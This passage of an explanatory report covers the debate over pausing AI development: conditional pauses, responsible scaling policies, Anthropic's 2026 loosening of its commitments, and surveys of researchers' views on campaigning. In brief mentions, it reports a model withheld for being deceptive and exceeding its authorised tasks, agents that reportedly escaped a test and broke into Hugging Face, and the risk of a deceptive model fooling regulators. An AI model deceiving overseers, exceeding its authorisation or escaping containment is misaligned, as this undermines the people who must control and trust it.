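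One reader complained in advance that the plan covered the merits of a pause but hardly touched the merits of campaigning for one. These are separate questions, because a campaign might lead to useful regulation or to a bad law whether or not the pause itself would be wise.

In *Pause For Thought* (October 2023), Scott Alexander summarized the debate and sorted the participants' views into five positions. They disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether anyone could achieve one, and whether it would make things better or worse. He would have expected them to agree easily, since they all thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world.

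| Position | What would happen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop training bigger models for six months or somewhat longer | Hardware keeps improving, and the most careful companies lose ground |
| Surgical pause | The leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead lasts | They may not know when that moment is near or how big their lead is |
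| Regulatory pause | Governments halt frontier models until a regulator is ready to examine them | A deceptive model might fool the regulator |
| Total stop | Governments ban frontier models altogether | Better algorithms and cheaper chips eventually let anyone build one |
| No pause | Development continues at its current speed | Safety researchers get no extra time |

Nobody in the debate defended the simple pause, although many participants had signed the March letter asking for one. Alexander thought the letter was a watered-down compromise between other positions, and that people had signed it to show support for one of them. This helps explain why Manheim could accuse Belrose of attacking a proposal that no participant had made.

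The surgical pause was the proposal closest to a conditional pause. If Western companies were about to build dangerous AI and China was two years behind, the companies could stop for just under two years, use the time for safety research, and still finish first. A single leading company could do this without a treaty or a law. But if its lead was really one year, the same pause would leave it a year behind. Supporters therefore recommended very cautious guesses about both the danger and the lead.

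Alexander leaned towards short, well-timed pauses. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent, but thought a world without advanced AI had a better than even chance of ruin or severe decline within a century. He said there had been little real debate, since most participants posted their positions and did not engage further. Manheim thought nearly all the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, which encouraged him because evidence can settle predictions.

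### A pause that waits for a test result

One of the anonymous participants, a researcher at a major AI lab, made the fullest case for a conditional pause. The researcher's ideal policy was a permanent worldwide halt, perhaps with one closely monitored government project to build safe AI, but they considered this unrealistic. They ranked the conditional pause first among the remaining options, followed by releasing new systems and fixing problems as they appeared. They were unsure whether a temporary pause at a fixed level of computing power was better or worse than this second option.

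Under the conditional pause, regulators would choose a dangerous ability and a standard test for it. One candidate was a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Developers would have to stop once a model could do, say, 80 percent of the necessary subtasks with 80 percent reliability. The limit would be set low enough to leave some room for error. To resume, a developer would have to produce enough evidence that the danger would not arise.

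A fixed limit on computing power has no such link to danger, and it also goes out of date. The researcher supposed that the resources needed to destroy the world fall by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2, so that after four years someone would need only a hundredth of the original amount. A limit that started at 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 10²⁴ in four years and to 10²³ in six. If a government left the limit unchanged, it would lose a hundredfold margin of safety in four years. The researcher gave no evidence for the rate of decline, and a conditional pause would have the same problem once a dangerous model had triggered it.

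The researcher still preferred to start later because safety researchers would have stronger models to study by then. Clearer evidence of danger would also make people more willing to stop, so the pause might last longer. And a conditional pause would be easier to agree on, since nobody would have to give up anything they are already doing, and most people accept that a company should not build a very dangerous system.

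An unconditional pause is easier to explain than a commitment to stop later, which matters because a public campaign gets "about five words" of attention. It is also harder to game and carries less risk of stopping too late. The researcher thought regulators could address that risk by setting a very low trigger, and did not expect the leading companies to cheat soon, partly because OpenAI had recently promised a large share of its computing power to a new safety team called Superalignment. OpenAI disbanded that team in May 2024.

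Before the debate opened, a reader had already objected to the timing, comparing developers to people who walk towards an abyss in thick mist and plan to halt at the last possible moment. The reader argued that stopping would require companies, governments and the public to agree, and that because nobody knew how long that would take, it was unwise to start only when tests showed danger. Another reader replied that every round of tests would thin the mist and that the results might persuade sceptics. During the debate, a supporter of a pause told the researcher that climate treaties take a decade or more to convene, so a government that waits for a dangerous test result will probably have no treaty ready.

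The researcher also opposed campaigning to the public for a pause, with moderate confidence. They thought public pressure had the huge advantage of getting more done, but would lead AI labs to do safety work that looked good to outsiders, when the best work was technical and hard to explain. In the extreme case, compliance and public relations departments would replace the safety teams. Governments might also choose measures that looked good over ones that worked, as they arguably had in banning plastic straws. The researcher thought the best alignment research happened inside the labs, and considered the risk of distorting it reason enough to decide against a public campaign.

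### Karnofsky on good and bad pauses

Holden Karnofsky, one of the most influential people in the safety community, had spent several months of 2023 helping to get responsible scaling policies adopted. People asked him whether he wanted a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, published on 27 October, Karnofsky (2023) answered that the world would pause immediately if it were all up to him, although he did not campaign for a pause. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

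Karnofsky saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and he did not think anyone could prepare for it in that time. If such AI arrived soon on the current path, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned systems between 10 and 90 percent. His ideal pause would be global, backed by regulation, and would stop work on more capable general models, on the most useful chips for training them, and on the algorithms that make training cheaper. Developers could take a small step forward when the risk was clearly negligible and would then stop again. He thought this cycle could plausibly last decades.

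He was much less sure about the pauses that a campaign was likely to produce. He compared two imaginary ones:

- Congress bans training runs above the level of the best current models, with broad public support, until scientists can convincingly put a limit on the risks. Karnofsky thought this would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first, other countries had not joined, and chips and algorithms kept improving. It would tell the world that the United States took the threat seriously.
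- A president limits large training runs by executive order. Enforcement is spotty, chips and algorithms keep improving, and the next party in power will probably cancel the order. He thought this would be bad, since developers could end up racing even faster afterwards.

Karnofsky acknowledged that both judgments were guesses. The executive order that Biden signed three days later was not a pause, but it was short-lived, which shows that Karnofsky was right to worry about how long such orders last.

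Company policies appealed to him because people who disagreed about AI could all support them. Some thought the danger was far off or ridiculous. Others thought researchers would solve the problems in time, or cared more about staying ahead of rival countries. They wouldn't back an immediate pause, but they could all agree to stop if a model proved dangerous enough. Good regulation was also hard to design, so he wanted companies to make a first attempt and learn from its faults.

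He admitted that governments might treat company policies as sufficient. He thought the risk was fairly low, because lawmakers would treat the companies' promises as a minimum if voters wanted strict rules, and the promises would be better than nothing if voters did not. He insisted that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

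Some readers thought Karnofsky was giving up on a pause too early. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that polls already showed support for one, and that public disgust could shut the industry down even without perfect laws. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that voters would support the version Karnofsky wanted, because stopping chip production for ten years would effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia.

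### The argument over responsible scaling policies

Anthropic's September 2023 policy divided models into AI Safety Levels. A model reached the third level if it could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself on its own. Higher levels required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

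Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), gave the most ambitious account of where this could lead in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Companies would first promise to stop at certain capabilities. Governments would then turn the promises into law, which would be politically easy once most of the industry had accepted them. By the time models could plausibly take over, the law would require developers to understand what was happening inside them or stop. Hubinger thought pause campaigners should write their conditions for resuming into these policies, and that someone who wanted a permanent stop could ask for conditions nobody could meet.

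Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped develop the idea, was more guarded in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, and that a durable global pause covering hardware would cut it further. He conceded that a company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction was hardly "responsible". The tenfold cut also depends on good implementation. If the chance of good implementation is *q*, and a badly implemented policy achieves nothing, the share of the risk that remains is 1 − 0.9*q*. At *q* = 0.5, 55 percent of the risk remains, compared with 10 percent if good implementation were certain.

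The critics mostly doubted the implementation. The commenter aaguirre told Hubinger that a company which pauses "until" it believes its models are safe is still in the race, with every reason to avoid pausing and to resume quickly. Aaguirre wanted outside bodies to decide, and wanted developers to show them that a system was safe before building it. Other readers argued that Anthropic's first commitments were mostly a list of security measures it could complete whenever it liked. Defenders answered that the company would still have to stop if it built a dangerous model before finishing the list.

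The computer scientist David Krueger disputed Hubinger's claim that developers could reliably test what a model was able to do. He said that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, such as chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in steps. Hubinger admitted that he had probably put it too strongly, but thought that such gains were small and that chain of thought did not help much with most tasks. Krueger's example turned out to be a good one. Within a year OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason in long chains of thought, which was far better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors, though the gain came from training as well as technique.

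The longest attack came on 25 October from simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. The writer worked on AI standards and had studied the nuclear industry, where American regulators require reactor designs in which core damage is expected no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic gave no such figures and called one danger "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Forecasters and researchers the writer asked put the annual risk of extinction from a third-level model above 1 percent, and some put it as high as 5 percent. Humanity's survival in the more than eighteen months since Anthropic applied third-level safeguards to a model in May 2025 doesn't test these estimates, because even a 5 percent annual risk would leave about a 92 percent chance of surviving that long.

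The writer simeon_c objected most strongly to an exception that the evaluation group ARC Evals, later renamed METR, had offered to companies. It let a company keep building dangerous models if the company believed that less careful rivals would otherwise do more harm. simeon_c called this the "white knight clause" and thought it made the commitment meaningless, since no company considers itself the bad guy. The writer also expected AI labs to promote a weak version of these policies by arguing that pausing was unrealistic, and policymakers to accept it because they could not tell it from a strong one.

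The central worry was that commitments to stop later could displace a strong law. Critics saw the commitments as a loss because they compared them with such a law, while defenders compared them with no law at all. One LessWrong reader objected that someone who is going to be killed does not negotiate over how many limbs to lose. Leahy and Alfour also alleged dishonesty.

Hubinger replied to simeon_c that nobody was claiming existing policies were sufficient. He thought early rules would make better ones easier to pass, because AI's growing economic effects would keep creating new opportunities to make policy. His critics thought there might not be time to use those opportunities.

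### What happened to the commitments

Part of Hubinger's scenario came true. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and GovAI describes the voluntary policies as a foundation for those rules. But Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, wrote in 2026 that no government had come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions.

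Karnofsky also credited the policy with getting Anthropic to build filters that make it much harder to trick the company's models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Building them took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he did not think it would have happened without a public commitment. He was less sure that the filters had been the best use of so much effort.

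Meanwhile Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several changes:

- In October 2024, a model's ability to copy itself and survive stopped being an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and became a reason for more tests. The interval between full assessments grew from three months to six.
- In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. Christiano had singled out an early form of this promise as especially valuable.
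- On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring third-level security to withstand sophisticated insiders.

Later that month Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4, became the first to need third-level safeguards. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of weakening its promises just as they began to matter. Anthropic said the dangers at that level did not depend much on theft by its own staff.

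The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

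Anthropic made the argument critics had predicted in 2023, but it did so by rewriting its policy in advance rather than by using an escape clause. METR's version of such a clause would have required a company to announce that its models were dangerous and that it was going ahead anyway. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky led the rewrite and explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to one. The next levels appeared to require security against foreign states, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach them within two years. He saw no way to build such defences in time without stopping or nearly stopping development, perhaps for years.

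He also described a "grey zone" that the 2023 plan had missed. Anthropic had added its third-level safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after an expensive controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The anonymous researcher had expected tests to produce clear evidence and make people more willing to stop. Instead, the results were inconclusive for a long period, during which a cautious company had reason to pause but nobody else had reason to join it. Karnofsky thought a company that paused alone then would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

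Karnofsky's account also supports the critics on competitive pressure. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, since the opposite finding would have forced Anthropic to stop. This was the incentive aaguirre had warned about, though Karnofsky did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions. He also feared that staff would follow the letter of unreasonable commitments and neglect their purpose. The anonymous researcher had expected public campaigning to distort safety work in much the same way.

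Some people who had relied on the commitment were angry. One LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had told critics to hold the company to it, and another quoted Karnofsky's 2023 post back at him. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer believed any AI company's safety promises. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, said the company was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI.

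Anthropic kept some conditions for stopping. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to the surgical pause in Alexander's summary. Anthropic will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors when all of them have strong protections. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the case that worried the company most. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

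In one respect, the new version followed its critics' advice. In 2023 simeon_c had asked companies to separate what they would do alone from what would make AI safe, and to promise stronger measures if everyone else accepted them. Anthropic now publishes its own plans alongside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. This makes the gap between the two easier to see, but no outside body can make the company close it.

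The dropped promise became a political problem for Anthropic that autumn. On 18 November 2026, shortly before the company's shares went on public sale, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's head had signed the same nonprofit's statement on extinction in 2023. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. Karnofsky had hoped that conditional pauses would unite people who disagreed about AI, but Anthropic's retreat from one had united some of them against the company.

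None of this shows, however, that company policies displaced a stronger law. California's legislature passed SB 1047 after the leading companies had published their policies, and the governor who vetoed it did not say that voluntary promises were enough. No one won the immediate pause that the critics preferred, so its supporters cannot show that it would have survived the same competition.

OpenAI then abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026), which the most pessimistic critics had not expected. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI was in a close race and still gave up a product because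 of a test result, which is some evidence that a company can keep to its own standards under competitive pressure.

OpenAI's decision to withhold one model from the public was a much smaller step than the one people had proposed in 2023. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided for itself what counted as a pass. It kept developing other models, and about seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would pause or significantly slow its development alone because of such a policy, and as of December 2026 none is known to have done so.

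## The objection that campaigning would alienate machine-learning researchers

Some members of the AI safety community thought a public campaign would turn the people who build AI against them. Safety tests, alignment research and promises to stop all depend on those people. Members had worried about this since at least 2016, and the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023 gave them a specific case to argue about.

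### The March letter and its signatures

Soon after the letter appeared, a LessWrong commenter called it "probably significantly net negative" because capabilities researchers, who work on making AI more powerful, would dislike it. The commenter thought that nobody could stop people from training a model as good as GPT-4 that ran on individual graphics chips, and that the people able to do this knew it. The commenter could imagine them "rushing harder" if they expected a legal crackdown.

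Other readers replied that campaigners could still stop larger models. Training one ten or a hundred times the size of GPT-4 would be so expensive that large companies would do most of it, and public pressure can restrain large companies. These readers addressed the point about enforcement but not the one about resentment, since a researcher can obey a rule and still want nothing more to do with the people who asked for it.

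One reader thought the worry applied mainly to the years before 2020 and to parts of European academia, and asked who could change the conversation if Yoshua Bengio could not. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had generally told this reader that alignment was very important. But researchers who talk to people in the safety community are probably friendlier to it than their colleagues are, so these conversations are weak evidence.

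The organisers published names before checking them, and the commenter who feared a backlash expected this to make it stronger. For a while the list included Xi Jinping, with his country's name misspelled, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about extinction risk, who had not signed. The organisers removed LeCun's name, but he had already heard about it.

Another commenter, who had helped run a petition supporting Scott Alexander, recalled that its organisers had read every name before adding it. The institute soon stopped displaying new names while it caught up, and said it had verified the most prominent ones directly. Mowshowitz thought the trouble might have arisen because the letter came out slightly earlier than planned.

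### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months after the March letter, was much easier for a researcher to sign. It was 22 words long, and a signatory did not have to support a pause or a new regulator, or have an opinion about GPT-4. The March letter had called for all its proposals at once, and one critic complained that the companies it was meant to stop seemed to have had no part in it.

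The center explained on its website that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and to show how many experts shared the concern. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that he had kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. He thought a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

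The center also checked names before publishing them. Signatories had to confirm their work email addresses, and the organisers then decided whether each person was notable enough to include. This led to the opposite complaint, that new names were appearing too slowly. Someone helping the organisers replied that the list would have more authority if every name met a certain standard, and that some people had missed the confirmation email.

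Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on AI risk. One forum reader who had also signed the March letter was pleased to see signatories who had said little about the issue before, such as the philosopher David Chalmers and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

The LessWrong post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* noted that the center had put eminent AI researchers, not Yudkowsky, at the top of its list. It argued that governments took the danger seriously largely because leading researchers did, and that if everyone who worried about AI left the field, the remaining researchers would tell governments there was no need for a pause. Although the post was criticising people who refused to work on AI, not campaigners, its argument also gives campaigners a practical reason to stay on good terms with researchers, since they need researchers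 to vouch for the danger.

The statement showed that many researchers would publicly endorse the fear of extinction when the text proposed no remedy. Signing it didn't indicate a position on the campaign for a pause, which some signatories supported and others opposed.

### Ngo's two futures

Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, made a broader version of the objection in a post about the September 2023 pause debate. He described two ways the safety community might develop and said he had exaggerated both.

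In the first scenario, the AI safety community knows more about the newest models than anyone else. The smartest young machine-learning researchers keep turning up because they want to talk about how the models work, and the atmosphere resembles the early days of hacker culture. They build demonstrations for fun, find ways to use AI in their own research, and pick up the main ideas of alignment as background knowledge. Constant practice with the models gives them good intuitions, which lead to research that explains how models work. When the public eventually demands regulation, plenty of competent people with reasonable views about the risks can join the new institutions and make them work.

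In the second, the community becomes much more like the environmentalist movement. It reaches more people but alienates many of the most competent people in the relevant fields. People at its gatherings tell visiting researchers that they are "worse than Hitler", which Ngo said had happened to a friend. Some members hesitate to pay for ChatGPT because they feel it adds to the problem. Others exaggerate the dangers of existing models to win support, and anyone who isn't depressed seems not to take the problem seriously.

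Ngo also expected this second community to obstruct useful research, as some environmentalists obstruct nuclear power. His examples were interpretability, adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave) and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI that is better than they are at a task). He thought nobody would openly want to slow this work down, but researchers would find it very hard to get access to the models they needed. He also expected the resulting regulations to be messy and full of loopholes, because the movement would care more about making a big statement than about the details.

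Ngo thought public campaigning for strong regulation could be valuable, and he too wanted AI to develop more slowly. He worried specifically about "pause AI" campaigning and asked campaigners to look for ways to get its benefits without closing off the first future.

Ngo added a note about his job at OpenAI after a reader suggested it. The reader recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after joining Google, and more cynical again after leaving. OpenAI would have lost money from a pause, which is a reason to be cautious about Ngo's judgment, but he also knew many of the researchers he was describing.

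Most of the people who responded to Ngo disagreed with him, as he acknowledged. One called the choice he posed a false dichotomy, because the community could agree with activists when they were right and disagree when they were wrong. Another worried that his approach relied on the judgment of people who would earn more money and have less stressful lives if they reached certain conclusions.

A more detailed reply reversed his two stories. In it, a community of researchers might make slow progress on interpretability, fail to prevent a disaster, and speed up the race by attracting talented people who then went to work on capabilities. A movement like environmentalism might build a broad coalition, win national laws and international cooperation, and direct hundreds of billions of dollars to solutions, as climate campaigners had done for clean energy.

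Ngo conceded that climate activists had done well at getting money for renewable energy. But he thought alignment research was harder to accelerate, because it is harder to measure, less limited by money and aimed at a moving target. He therefore valued a culture of clear thinking more than success at activism. His argument applies to the comparison with clean energy but not to the one with climate law. If the world needs an international agreement to slow AI, better research alone will not produce it.

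Ngo and a commenter disagreed about boycotting ChatGPT partly because they had different people in mind. Ngo compared an AI safety worker who refused to use the best AI to someone trying to join the original hacker culture without using computers. The commenter replied that almost none of the people who might boycott ChatGPT were AI researchers. The commenter also knew climate activists who gave up flying without talking about it, and thought this made them more convincing when opponents challenged them. Ngo agreed about the wider population but not about people who worked on safety.

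### What surveys of researchers show

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* in 2012 and 2013, long before the campaign. On average, respondents saw about a one in three chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. But 65 percent of those contacted through conferences on general AI replied, compared with 10 percent of a Greek association of published AI researchers, so people already interested in the subject were much more likely to answer.

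The best evidence about changes in researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, which has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences many of the same questions since 2016. Katja Grace, who wrote the 2022 essay about slowing AI, led these surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance that human-level AI turns out extremely badly (for example, human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
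| Median chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

The 2023 survey took place in October, about seven months after the March letter. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The mean answer to the general question about extinction was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because some researchers gave very high figures.

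Most of the researchers surveyed wanted more safety research, but they disagreed about whether AI progress should slow down. When asked what speed of progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, about 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress.

The share of researchers who wanted more safety research rose by one percentage point. It should have fallen if the campaign had caused most researchers to reject safety. Most of the increase since 2016 came before the campaign, so it is also hard to credit campaigners with winning researchers over.

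But the surveys cannot isolate the campaign's effect. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and both could have made researchers more worried. The share who wanted more safety research could therefore have risen even if the campaign itself lowered it. AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, so the surveys covered slightly different populations. Researchers could also think safety research is important and still dislike the people who campaign for it.

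Angry researchers might also refuse to answer a survey run by Grace. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she mentioned a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10 percent of nonrespondents had stayed away because of their opinions, though she thought even this was probably too high. Suppose the figure is right and all of these people put the risk at zero. With a 15 percent response rate, they would make up 0.10 × 85 = 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If the other nonrespondents resemble those who answered, the true median is at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, because (50 − 8.5)/91.5 = 0.45. According to Grace, the answer at that percentile is still 5 percent.

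The figure also stayed at 5 percent when AI Impacts counted only respondents who had given the effects of very advanced AI little or no thought, so the median probably doesn't depend on safety enthusiasts. There could still be a minority of alienated researchers, since they might not move the median much.

Some researchers disliked the survey itself. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. In *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", he said the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without explaining how it would happen, and drew attention away from more urgent problems. The critics feared this kind of reaction, although van Erven was objecting to vague questions, not to a demand to stop AI.

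Later studies have been smaller. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power and resources. The link between familiarity and concern might mean that explaining the arguments would persuade more researchers, or that people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety.

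Surveys provide less evidence about researchers' views on regulation. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 long interviews, researchers at leading companies regularly discussed AI that improves itself, while academics were systematically sceptical. Participants doubted that red lines (fixed limits that developers must not cross) would work as regulation, and preferred transparency rules for companies. The sample is too small to show what most researchers think, but it suggests that a researcher may share the campaigners' fear and still reject their remedy. Eminent academics had split in much the same way over SB 1047.

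AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace said the results were still to come. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was about 53 percent larger than the 2023 one, but its response rate was only 4 percent, so differences between those who replied and those who didn't could have skewed its results more.

### Dissent inside the companies

Researchers at AI companies had other reasons to keep quiet. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke about serious risks. They said broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Before such protections existed, employees' silence was poor evidence of whether they supported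 or opposed the campaign.

More researchers spoke out in 2026. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that one researcher had just left Anthropic and another had left OpenAI over ethical concerns. Staff from different companies also organised together over other issues. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* described a petition for limits on military AI.

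The largest public show of support came on 28 July, with the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. An early count, which Mowshowitz reproduced, compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

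| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatures | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, because the totals include staff who do other jobs. But half of the signatures came from Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about AI safety and attracts employees who share that worry. Many of its signatories were never among the hostile researchers whom campaigners might have alienated or won over.

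The letter's wording suggests that its organisers had learned to avoid what put researchers off. Mowshowitz credited its success to asking for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown, using the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and not spelling out the full danger. One OpenAI signatory called it the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. This fits a milder version of the 2023 objection, that calls for a pause put off some researchers who would support a more cautious request.

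Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, thought the letter's cautious wording was still "softpedaling". Its opening sentence said that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers praising the better commutes a bridge would bring when some of them expected it to collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the sentence was too soft but thought it was necessary to get so many important signatures.

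Researchers seem to have come to support a slowdown mainly because of what AI systems did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the cause had moved from academics and other outside critics to co-founders and chief scientists inside the companies. It attributed the change to a series of alarming disclosures, including the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Years of campaigning may have made these researchers quicker to see such an incident as a warning, but nobody has measured that effect.

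Researchers and companies did not all agree. The programmer Simon Willison noted that another open letter that summer defended open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that Anthropic was conspicuously missing from its signatories.

By September, some researchers were criticising their own employers. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Marks thought researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods to "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Coxon urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions instead of staying quiet.

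Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

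Mills's report is hard to dismiss because it has so many sources, but people who talk to a reporter about a danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. The report therefore shows that serious dissent exists, but not how common it is. It also describes a few insiders who came to demand more than the March 2023 letter, which would still have allowed companies to train models up to the level of GPT-4.

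The March letter did not make its organisers unwelcome among researchers either. Max Tegmark, whose institute published it, later sat on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) with Bengio, Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others. Dozens of researchers from universities and AI companies contributed to the document. They had chosen to attend a safety conference, so they do not represent the profession, but they were willing to work with a prominent campaigner.

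This evidence counts against the fear that researchers would turn against safety altogether. It also weakens Ngo's contrast between his two futures, since by 2026 the safety community had both a street movement and many allies inside the companies. But it can't show how many talented people stayed away because of the campaign, since they would not appear on any list of signatories.

### What would settle the question

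The most useful data would come from an experiment that randomly assigned machine-learning researchers to read a call for a pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction, or something unrelated. It would then ask them whether they would work with safety researchers or support particular laws. Because the groups would be random, news about AI would affect them all equally.

The experiment would need a large sample. Suppose 70 percent of researchers normally support more safety research, and the experimenter wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each group then needs 15.7 × 0.7 × 0.3/0.05² ≈ 1,300 respondents. Two groups would need 2,600 responses, which would take more than 17,000 invitations at a 15 percent response rate. This is feasible, since AI Impacts sent about 20,000 invitations in 2023.

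Reading one message differs from living through years of protests, so someone would also have to survey the same researchers repeatedly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a small version of this design, comparing opinions before and after a public event at Harvard. The best time to start surveying machine-learning researchers would have been before March 2023. A new study could still compare their answers just before and after the next major protest or open letter, if no important model release or accident occurred in the same weeks.

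Ngo's prediction was mainly about where the most capable people choose to work, so testing it would require records of job offers and departures, rather than opinions alone. If strong candidates began turning down safety jobs after prominent campaigns and gave the campaigns as their reason, Ngo would have the evidence that his argument lacked in 2023. If they kept accepting those jobs at the same rate, the campaigns would appear to have driven away little talent.

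## The objection that campaigning would make AI safety partisan

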